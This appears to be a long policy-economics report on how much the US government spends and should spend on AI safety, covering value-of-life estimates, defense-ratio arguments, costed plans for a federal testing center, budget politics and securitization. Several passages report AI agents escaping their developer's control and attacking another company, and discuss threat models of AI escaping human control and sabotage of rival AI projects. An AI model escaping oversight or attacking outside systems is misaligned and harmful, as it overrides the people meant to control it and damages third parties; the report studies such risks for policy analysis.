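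The US effort became serious in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that without any defense, the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it is 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the program has halved it. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million for each of 340 million people, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion:

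$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $740,000 per life

She rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If the halving is permanent, as she supposes, counting later decades would lower the figure further. Upkeep or a less effective program would raise it.

In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, so lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending. Spending may be low because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the work to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley point out that an alliance could afford measures that would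 not be worthwhile for one country paying alone, but somebody has to organize it.

Asteroid defense spending is in some ways a better guide than military spending to how much the government values saving lives, because it has one purpose and scientists can estimate the danger from known objects. It shows that the government does not pay the regulatory value of a life to prevent extinction. The case for AI spending remains even at $0.75 million per life, since removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be worth $7,500 to each American, or about $255 billion a year for a decade. Uncertainty about whether money can remove the risk matters much more here than a tenfold disagreement about the value of a life.

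### In proportion to defense

Lee's *AI Belief-Consistency Letter* states the argument from defense most clearly. It is written as an open letter to policymakers, but Lee is its only listed signatory. Its central claim is that a government spending 8,000 times less on AI safety than on the military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

Lee divides US military spending of about $800 billion by $0.1 billion for AI safety to get a ratio of 8,000. The comparison is uneven because the AI safety figure is an estimate for the whole world. Using only the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI center, would raise the ratio to 80,000. Lee then assumes that the military danger to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe killing one person in ten. Dividing that chance by 8,000 gives 0.001 percent for AI. In the 2022 tournament,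 the median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent and the median AI specialist 12 percent.

The letter adds a neat point about confidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.05 percent chance that further study would persuade him that the experts are right and the risk is at least 2 percent. His present estimate must then be at least

0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percent

So he can hold an estimate below 0.001 percent only if he is more than 99.95 percent sure that he would never accept the experts' view. This part of the argument is sound and is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk entirely, but it does not show how much to spend.

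Readers who commented on the letter said as much. One called the opening a non sequitur, since the right ratio of spending need not match the ratio of the risks. Lee's answer is in a footnote, which assumes that an extra 10 percent of spending would reduce both risks by a similar percentage. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let x be the spending against a danger, L the expected deaths that remain, and k the percentage by which deaths fall when spending rises by 1 percent. One more dollar prevents k × L / x deaths. A government gets the most from a fixed sum when the last dollar does equal good in both places, which requires

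AI spending / military spending = (k for AI × L for AI) / (k for military × L for military)

If k is the same for AI and the military, it cancels, and spending should be proportional to risk. The commenter was right about the letter's main text, but the conclusion follows once the footnote is included. If k for AI is a hundredth of k for the military, the AI budget should be a hundredth of what the letter implies.

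Another commenter made this objection, saying that what matters is the change that extra spending makes. Lee replied that uncertainty can't lower the expected effect very far. If there is a 50 percent chance that money works as well against AI risk as against military risk, and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing, it is still half as effective on average. That is correct, but there is no evidence for the 50 percent figure. The footnote's example, in which 10 percent more spending cuts the risk by 10 percent, is also hard to believe at today's budgets. It implies that doubling spending, by adding $100 million, could roughly halve the risk from AI.

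The same commenter worried that money meant for safety would speed up AI development instead. Lee answers that if the letter brought an extra $1 billion to each, safety funding would grow at least fivefold, while spending on AI development, at $200 billion or more a year, would rise by half a percent or less. This is reassuring if safety money pays for safety work, which the commenter doubted.

Lee had the most trouble with a commenter's question about what the money would buy. The commenter argued that a military can order more of what it already has, but nobody knows how to order AI safety. Lee replied with the example of a country whose enemies have built drone swarms that defeat all its weapons. Its experts disagree about the remedy and every defense they test fails, but Lee argued that the country would hardly cut its military budget a hundredfold. The commenter was not persuaded and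 replied, "Concrete plans translate into a budget." Lee then suggested spending on better security at AI laboratories, safety methods that are promising but expensive to apply, university grants, public education, and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if the government had to shut AI systems down in an emergency.

The drone example justifies paying for many experiments before anyone has a solution, but experiments cost much less than equipping an army. DARPA, which exists to fund such experiments, has a budget of about half a percent of Lee's $800 billion. The reserve for an emergency shutdown is the only item on Lee's list that could plausibly require defense-sized sums.

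Lee doesn't give a total for AI spending, but the letter's figures can be used to calculate one. The superforecasters' estimate implies 2.13/8 of $800 billion, or $213 billion a year. The AI specialists' 12 percent implies $1.2 trillion a year, more than the military budget.

### Costing the tasks

The Institute for Progress listed the tasks given to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and by the Commerce Secretary, estimated the staff needed for each, and compared the result with staffing at similar bodies. It estimated that a limited center, able to run basic tests on new models and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. A center equipped for every task would cost up to $84 million a year.

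| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Management, support, computing, contracts and other overhead | about $32 million |

The think tank compares the total to the price of one F-35 fighter. Its $850 million figure for matching Britain's share of government spending is probably too high, for the reason given earlier. The figure is based on Britain's spending, not on the cost of specific tasks.

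*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a more ambitious plan that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It adds emergency warnings to the president and a computing facility secure enough to resist theft by a hostile government. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would need that level of security because some tests require a copy of the developer's whole model.

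The two estimates are close, which is mildly encouraging, but both use the British institute as a model and come from people who want a larger American one. Some of the $84 million would go to promoting American standards abroad, which is not safety spending. Neither estimate covers how much risk the center would remove. Costing the tasks is the requirements approach that Enthoven and Rowen criticized at the Pentagon. It works tolerably here because the sums are small and it is clear what they would buy.

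### Why the answers are so far apart

The table shows how much each budget would have to lower the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe to break even. The figures are for a catastrophe that kills one American in ten, or 34 million people, with each life valued at $10 million.

| Budget | Yearly sum | Break-even cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped center | $84 million | 1 in 4 million |
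| FAS, upper estimate without setup | $155 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, AI items only | $1 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
| Lee, superforecasters' risk | $213 billion | 1 in 1,600 |
| Jones, 1 percent of GDP | $310 billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| Lee, AI specialists' risk | $1.2 trillion | 1 in 280 |

Spending $310 billion a year could not break even on the middle estimate of AI risk used earlier, 0.08 percent a year (1 in 1,250), even if it removed all of the risk. On the high estimate of 0.6 percent, it would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk. If the catastrophe kills everyone, as Jones assumes, the required reduction is a tenth as large. On the low estimate of 0.03 percent, the $84 million would need to remove less than a thousandth of the risk to break even.

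Most of the gap arises because these budgets measure different things. Jones estimates how much a society should be willing to give up, assuming that spending reduces the risk at a given rate. Lee's proportion brings AI spending into line with another budget, regardless of what that budget achieves. The Institute for Progress estimates the cost of one office, leaving out research grants, the companies' own safety work and any restriction on what companies may build. Shulman and Thornley use nearly the same value of life as Jones but arrive at $1 billion a year for AI, because they started with a list of projects and used that value to judge whether the list was worth its cost.

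Another reason is that the largest costs might never appear in a budget. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones and Chevalier present their work, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically (Gans, in *I think we will be ok*). He thinks nobody will do that because AI is too valuable. Testing and security also have some value, but he is right that slowing AI would mean giving up its economic benefits. If AI were adding 1 percent to GDP and a government delayed that gain by a year, the country would lose about $310 billion without any public spending. The 4 percent of GDP in Jones's comparison with Covid-19 was also lost activity, not public spending. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which reports on another economic model, also finds a case for massive spending and adds that in some scenarios people would prefer not to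 develop transformative AI at all.

### How fast the field could absorb money

The Institute for Progress estimates a cost of $350,000 per technical employee, so $310 billion would pay for almost 900,000. FAS wants to recruit 80 to 150, and expects its center to need more than 18 months to reach full capacity, partly because the secure facility takes a long time to build. If CAISI's budget doubled every year, it would reach $80 million in three years and $310 billion in about fifteen.

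The field could probably absorb the smaller sums easily. Britain already runs an institute on about $88 million a year. The Institute for Progress says that the number of staff working on hidden backdoors and on resistance to deliberate attacks could grow much further before returns diminished, because nobody yet knows how to build good tests for either. Coefficient Giving, one of the main private funders, reports that extra money for known opportunities is still very useful, and admits that it was slow to expand its own funding of technical safety work. A funder has some interest in saying that its field needs more money, but this admission is more credible because it reflects badly on the funder's own record.

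There is hardly any evidence on budgets between about $1 billion and $100 billion a year. Computing and securing commercial data centers could both absorb a lot of money quickly, but nobody in this debate has published a costed plan on that scale. A government that appropriated the money before it had a plan would probably give much of it to the companies that build AI, since they employ most of the people who can do the work, and it would have trouble telling safety research from product development. It could instead increase the budget severalfold each year, checking results before each increase, and would lose little by this if it could not have spent the larger sums well anyway. But AI may advance faster than institutions do, in which case starting late would do more harm than wasting some money early.

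### What defense captures and what it would distort

Defense spending reflects some things that a value per life misses. A country would fight an invader who promised to kill nobody, because its people also care about governing themselves. Some of the AI outcomes that worry researchers also threaten self-government. The survey by Grace and colleagues asked about a permanent and severe loss of human control as well as extinction, and a calculation based only on deaths would put the harm from that loss at zero if nobody died. An analyst can add a sum for lost self-government, and although wage studies of dangerous jobs can't be used to estimate it, defense budgets at least show that it is large.

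Defense budgets also show that voters will pay several percent of GDP for decades for protection against disasters that may never come. Chevalier is right that $10 million per life, an estimate based on small risks to individuals, may not describe what people would pay to avoid extinction. Defense spending is evidence of what they will pay for protection against collective dangers, and it suggests that a budget of many billions for AI safety would be politically possible if the public feared AI as it fears foreign armies. Defense planners also prepare before they know how likely a threat is, which makes sense when expertise and secure buildings take years to acquire.

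But a ratio to defense would carry over the faults of the defense budget. That budget also pays for influence abroad and jobs in particular districts, and some of the nuclear arsenal came from rivalry between services that got their warheads free. Lee's rule would count all of it as spending to prevent catastrophe. The Senate's draft for 2027 is also almost 30 percent higher than the $831 billion that the Institute for Progress gives for the Pentagon in 2026. The rule would have raised the AI safety budget by the same proportion, though the reasons for the increase were munitions and foreign rivals.

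Values per life also have a bad record here, since the most prominent estimate, by Jones, seems to count ten years of costs as one year's. But Jones published every assumption, so readers can find the problem and calculate how much it matters. A budget set as a fraction of defense spending contains no estimate of what the money achieves, so nobody could find the same mistake in it.

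## Why AI safety budgets are small

Cost can't explain why CAISSI gets only $10 million a year, since even the fully equipped center that the Institute for Progress proposed would cost only $84 million. Researchers who study why governments neglect prevention usually blame interest groups, voters, free riding, unfamiliar dangers or budgeting habits, but officials may also have sound reasons for spending little. The events of 2026 help test some of these explanations, because AI became a prominent danger and an election issue that year while CAISSI's budget stayed the same.

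### Contractors and voters

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If 150 million taxpayers shared the $9.4 billion for Golden Dome in the Senate's draft, each would pay about $63, and few would take an afternoon to fight the program. A contractor that expected a tenth of the money could justify spending millions to defend it. Senator Jeff Merkley, who opposes the program, calls it a "massive giveaway to defense contractors" in his office's *CBO Tells Merkley*. CAISSI is so small that no company or district depends on it.

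Studies of congressional voting support a weaker version of this explanation. James Lindsay's *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) found that ideology predicted votes on strategic weapons much better than local contracts did. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) found more support for defense spending among members whose districts rely heavily on it. Local jobs may therefore matter more for continuing a weapons program than for starting one. If so, a lack of contractors would explain why nobody defends CAISI's budget, but not why Congress set it so low.

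Voters may also give politicians little reason to pay for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If so, moving $100 million a year from relief to preparedness would have prevented about $1.5 billion of damage, but probably lost the president's party votes.

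These voters may not be short-sighted, since they can see a relief check but can't easily tell whether a flood barrier was a wise precaution or a favor to a builder. AI testing is even harder for them to judge, because it takes place out of sight and succeeds when nothing happens. But the study covers floods and storms, which recur in the same places, and nobody has measured whether voters reward spending on AI safety.

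### Benefits to other countries

Reducing AI risk is partly a global public good, meaning every country benefits whether or not it helps pay. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that one country can supply alone, such as deflecting an asteroid, from goods that require every country to take part, such as eradicating a disease. AI safety has elements of both. Any government can use a testing method that another has developed, but one reckless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful.

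A US government that counted only its own citizens would spend much less than the world should want, but it would still have reason to spend more than $10 million. The $84 million center would break even for US citizens alone if it lowered the yearly risk by 1 in 4 million.

Britain's spending is also hard to reconcile with free riding. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that the largest member of a group tends to pay more than its share of a common good because it benefits most. Yet Britain spends far more on its AI institute than the United States does, despite having a much smaller economy. The United States does benefit from Britain's spending. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models and the American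 center with none. But when members of Congress discussed the center's budget in June and July, the reported arguments were about its workload and hiring, not about leaving the work to Britain.

### Dangers without a precedent

The law professor Jonathan Wiener argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that people neglect rare catastrophes because they judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. He also argues that people become numb to very large death tolls, and that the threat of lawsuits deters nobody if the disaster would destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that officials with short terms gain little from preventing disasters that would probably come after they leave office.

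The history of civil defense fits this explanation fairly well, since the money came during the Berlin crisis and disappeared afterward. But the United States has spent trillions of dollars to prevent a nuclear exchange, which, like an AI catastrophe, has never happened. Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons could do, though, whereas nobody has seen AI kill large numbers of people. It is also reasonable to think an unprecedented danger less likely, although a good safety record for older AI systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

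AI risk gained a vivid example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians responded with inquiries. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The incident can't have prompted the main proposals to give CAISSI more money, because the administration's $28 million request and the House committee's $15 million both date from before July.

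### Small starting points

Budget officials and legislators usually start from last year's figure and argue about the change, a habit the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). This slows the growth of new programs. At 10 percent growth a year, a $10 million office would take more than 22 years to reach $84 million. Stopgap laws slow growth further by extending the previous year's spending.

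Appropriators are evidently cautious about more than AI safety, since they also resisted funding a program with powerful backing that uses AI to speed up science. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The stopgap also held the program to 2026 funding levels.

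But appropriators can raise budgets quickly when they want to. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, from $235 million to $450 million. The November summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the bureau $414.2 million and does not mention CAISSI. The bureau and CAISSI are both part of the Commerce Department and get their money from the same bill. The House's $215 million increase for the bureau is more than 21 times CAISSI's entire budget, so a small starting point may slow growth but does not prevent it.

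Political scientists call this combination of long stability and sudden jumps punctuated equilibrium. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar for CAISI. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, and then a frightening event could create a lot of interest in expanding the center. He may be right, but a theory that allows for both stability and jumps is difficult to test unless someone specifies in advance how frightening an event must be to cause a jump.

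### Reasons that do not imply failure

Officials may take AI risk seriously but doubt that a larger center with no authority would reduce it much. Developers don't have to follow the center's advice, and Transformer reports that its tests had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration also stopped the center from publishing assessments in June. Officials may instead think the risk is tiny, but this is less plausible because only a strong version of that view would justify refusing $84 million, given the 1-in-4-million threshold.

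The appropriation may also be small because some people think companies should pay, since they create the risk and profit from the systems. The US government already charges drug makers for reviewing their products and nuclear plant operators for most of the cost of regulating them. A testing office funded by similar fees could be large even with a tiny appropriation, but no law requires AI developers to pay them. In September, President Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

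A shortage of experts may also make it hard to spend more money well, but it does not explain a budget as low as $10 million, because Britain has already hired more than three times as many people as the American center. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that experts in AI testing could easily earn more in the private sector. A budget of $100 million would pay for about 285 people, ten times as many as the center can afford now, and it probably could not hire them all in a year. But Kratsios treated the difficulty as a reason for more funding, and said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported.

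### The amendment for $100 million

The clearest attempt to raise CAISSI's funding came before the July disclosure. On June 25, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to make the center permanent and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's passage. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the amendment.

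Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, reports instead that a procedural rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million. The accounts conflict on whether Obernolte formally offered the amendment, but not necessarily on why it failed. He may have raised it to make his point, knowing the rule would block it. The bill's $20 million matches the ceiling, which supports the procedural explanation.

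Adopting the amendment would not have given CAISSI any money, because appropriators decide separately how much to provide. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, so no vote shows who opposed the larger sum. The record would not distinguish a member who left the budget alone because they thought the risk was negligible from one who thought it was serious but expected no electoral benefit from funding a testing office.

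The next month, at the hearing with Kratsios, Obernolte said the center would probably need closer to $100 million. He cited OpenAI's disclosure the day before as a sign that the center's work was urgent. Funding stayed at $10 million partly because of the stopgap law, and this does not show that Congress considered and rejected an increase after the incident. The incident and the public's concern did not make Congress act faster than its usual budget process.

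### What the AI industry wanted

OpenAI has asked for a larger CAISSI budget, which suggests that AI companies are not what keeps it small. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to fund the Commerce Department's testing and to reject a requirement for government approval before a model's release. His motive may be commercial as much as concern for safety, since voluntary testing at public expense could reassure customers and weaken the case for stricter rules, at little cost to the companies.

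In September, after more incidents with rogue agents, OpenAI changed its position and called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and incident reporting (The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*). It also backed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. OpenAI said it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, although a company might prefer one national standard to many state ones.

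The industry's election money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political network funded by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, favors light regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, favors stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their combined spending would have paid for the Institute for Progress's full center for more than a year.

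The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the June primary, but the contest drew so many complaints from OpenAI employees that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift. The networks then became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

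The AI groups' election results are hard to interpret. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Public First backed 17, and ten won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, but that count includes the crypto industry, which spent much more on such races than the AI groups did. None of these figures shows whether the money changed a vote in Congress.

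The industry may have hurt CAISSI's budget indirectly, since a dispute over regulation can block money for testing even if nobody objects to the money. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broader AI bill that would have authorized $100 million for the center and overridden many state AI laws, some of which Leading the Future's funders oppose. According to Transformer, most Democrats found the override too broad, and it all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress.

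### What the midterms may change

Public indifference no longer explains the small budget well. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to slow AI development, says four in five Americans, and almost 80 percent of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

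But voters can be concerned about AI without wanting a larger testing office. Many were angry about data centers, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) also emphasizes this opposition. A candidate could satisfy these voters without mentioning CAISSI, so the election did not show whether they would reward spending on prevention.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

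A separate AI law would still be difficult to pass. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. They would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto. Wiblin therefore suggests putting money for CAISSI into one of the large spending bills, which a president can't easily veto without shutting down part of the government. The new majority could do this in the 2027 budget if Congress replaces the current stopgap spending bill with another that lasts until March.

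That budget would be a better test than anything in 2026. A large increase would suggest that party control and the budget calendar had mattered more than the lack of contractors or the benefits to other countries, since the last two will not have changed. If the new majority leaves the center near $10 million, its members may doubt the risk or the center's usefulness, or see no political reward in paying for it. It would take a debate over a specific sum, with members giving their reasons, to begin to distinguish these possibilities.

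## Presenting AI risk as a matter of national security

Advocates who expect little from ordinary budget politics can present AI risk as a threat to national security. Political scientists call this securitization, a concept that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, security is a status that people give to an issue, not an objective condition. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that people would normally resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or control over private companies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies this theory to AI policy in the United States, Europe and China.

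*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that declaring an issue a matter of national security works only if the public or the legislature accepts the declaration and tolerates the extraordinary response. Congress accepted Kennedy's case for fallout shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but not the following year.

Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so a government can securitize a genuine danger as easily as an imaginary one. Buzan and his coauthors thought most issues were better left to ordinary politics, where opponents can question both the threat and the remedy.

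### What the label could bring

Defense and intelligence agencies already have much of what AI testing lacks, including secure computing facilities, staff with clearances and budgets in the billions. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports.

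Security powers can also bind companies that are free to ignore a safety office. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The episode also shows that officials can use such powers without a settled procedure. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders, and the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

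Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, access to powerful models before release. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, plus another 30 if necessary, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. By contrast, President Trump's order of June 2 set up voluntary access for up to 30 days and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

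The bill would give the government far more authority than CAISI has ever had. It also has a sponsor from each party, which is some evidence that a security argument can attract support that a regulatory one might not. But the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless it passes very soon.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most developed argument for treating AI as a security problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They see threats from rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. To counter terrorists, they propose nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and training models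 to refuse dangerous requests. They also want states to compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armed forces.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is best known for proposing a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to build an AI system far more capable than people, its rivals have reason to fear that it might succeed and dominate them, or fail and produce a system that nobody controls. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would not start.

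The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the project was doing, and hackers or insiders would then quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data center itself. Hendrycks and his coauthors think defense is impractical, because hypersonic missiles can reach any data center above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

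*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but objects that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. It adds that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

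Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A government can usually tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, but it may not know whether a data center is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest inspections. They also suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI system would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied with agreed limits, so that no human inspector would see secrets.

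This strategy would make AI safety spending even harder to measure. A cyberattack on a foreign project might prevent a disaster, protect a commercial lead, or both, and the attacking agency's budget would look the same in each case.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

A congressional advisory body had already proposed a more aggressive approach. In its first recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give the project a DX rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which would require suppliers to fill its orders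 before others.

All 12 commissioners, appointed by leaders of both parties, voted for the report. The recommendation specifies no amount and does not mention safety. According to Hendrycks and his coauthors, the original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP. The same share today would be about $125 billion a year, or 12,500 times CAISSI's budget.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the plan, although it also views AI through "a national security lens." Satellites could easily spot the facility, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. China would also have strong reason to attack or sabotage the project rather than wait for the United States to either dominate it or lose control of the system. People who agree that AI is a security problem can therefore disagree about whether the government should speed up or slow down AI development.

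### Has the label brought safety money?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government had already committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became the institute, so the institute's £66 million a year doesn't show that the new name attracted generous funding.

The American center dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that the renamed center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign models and leading unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security. The second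 name change followed President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center's allocation stayed at $10 million a year through both changes.

This is only a weak test of whether a security label increases funding. The first new name emphasized standards and innovation, not security, and the second came a day before the fiscal year ended, too late to affect that year's budget. But after giving the center more security work, the administration requested $28 million for it for fiscal 2027, so the change in mission may still lead to an increase.

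Other requests and proposals for fiscal 2027 show more clearly which kinds of security work attract money.

| Purpose | Sum for fiscal 2027 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding drone production | $53.6 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure for defense | $46 billion | Requested through reconciliation |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | $2.68 billion | Senate proposal |
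| Export control bureau | $450 million | House proposal |
| CAISSI | $28 million | Administration's request |

The $46 billion is 4,600 times the center's current allocation. Congress has not approved it, and MeriTalk reports that House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". But the figure shows how much the administration wanted to spend once it treated AI as a military matter. The Senate's proposed increase for the cybersecurity agency, about $77 million, is more than seven times the center's budget. That agency and the export control bureau do familiar work that mostly concerns hostile outsiders. A government can accept that AI is a security issue and still give very little money to an office that tests American models.

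Private investors have followed governments into military AI. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, cites estimates that American and European defense startups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. She warns that AI companies and armed forces may come to depend on each other. If investors lost confidence in AI, governments might then feel obliged to support the companies financially for strategic reasons. That support would not necessarily extend to AI safety work.

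### Racing and exaggerated threats

Presenting AI as a contest with an enemy can make officials accept a greater risk of disaster. Let q be the chance that a rival wins the race if a government holds back, and s the harm of losing the race as a fraction of the harm of losing control of AI. If racing would guarantee victory unless the government lost control, the government should race whenever the probability of losing control is below

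q × s

Suppose officials think the rival has an even chance of winning and that losing the race would be 40 percent as bad as losing control. They would accept up to a 20 percent risk of losing control. If they believed that losing the race was just as bad, they would accept 50 percent. The rule ignores the chance that the rival would lose control instead, and counting that chance would make holding back look even worse. It also ignores the possibility that the rival is racing only because the government is.

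Hendrycks and his coauthors contrast such reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said that a chance above three in a million of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere would be too high. A 20 percent risk is almost 70,000 times that. They compare a race in which several countries accept such risks to global Russian roulette.

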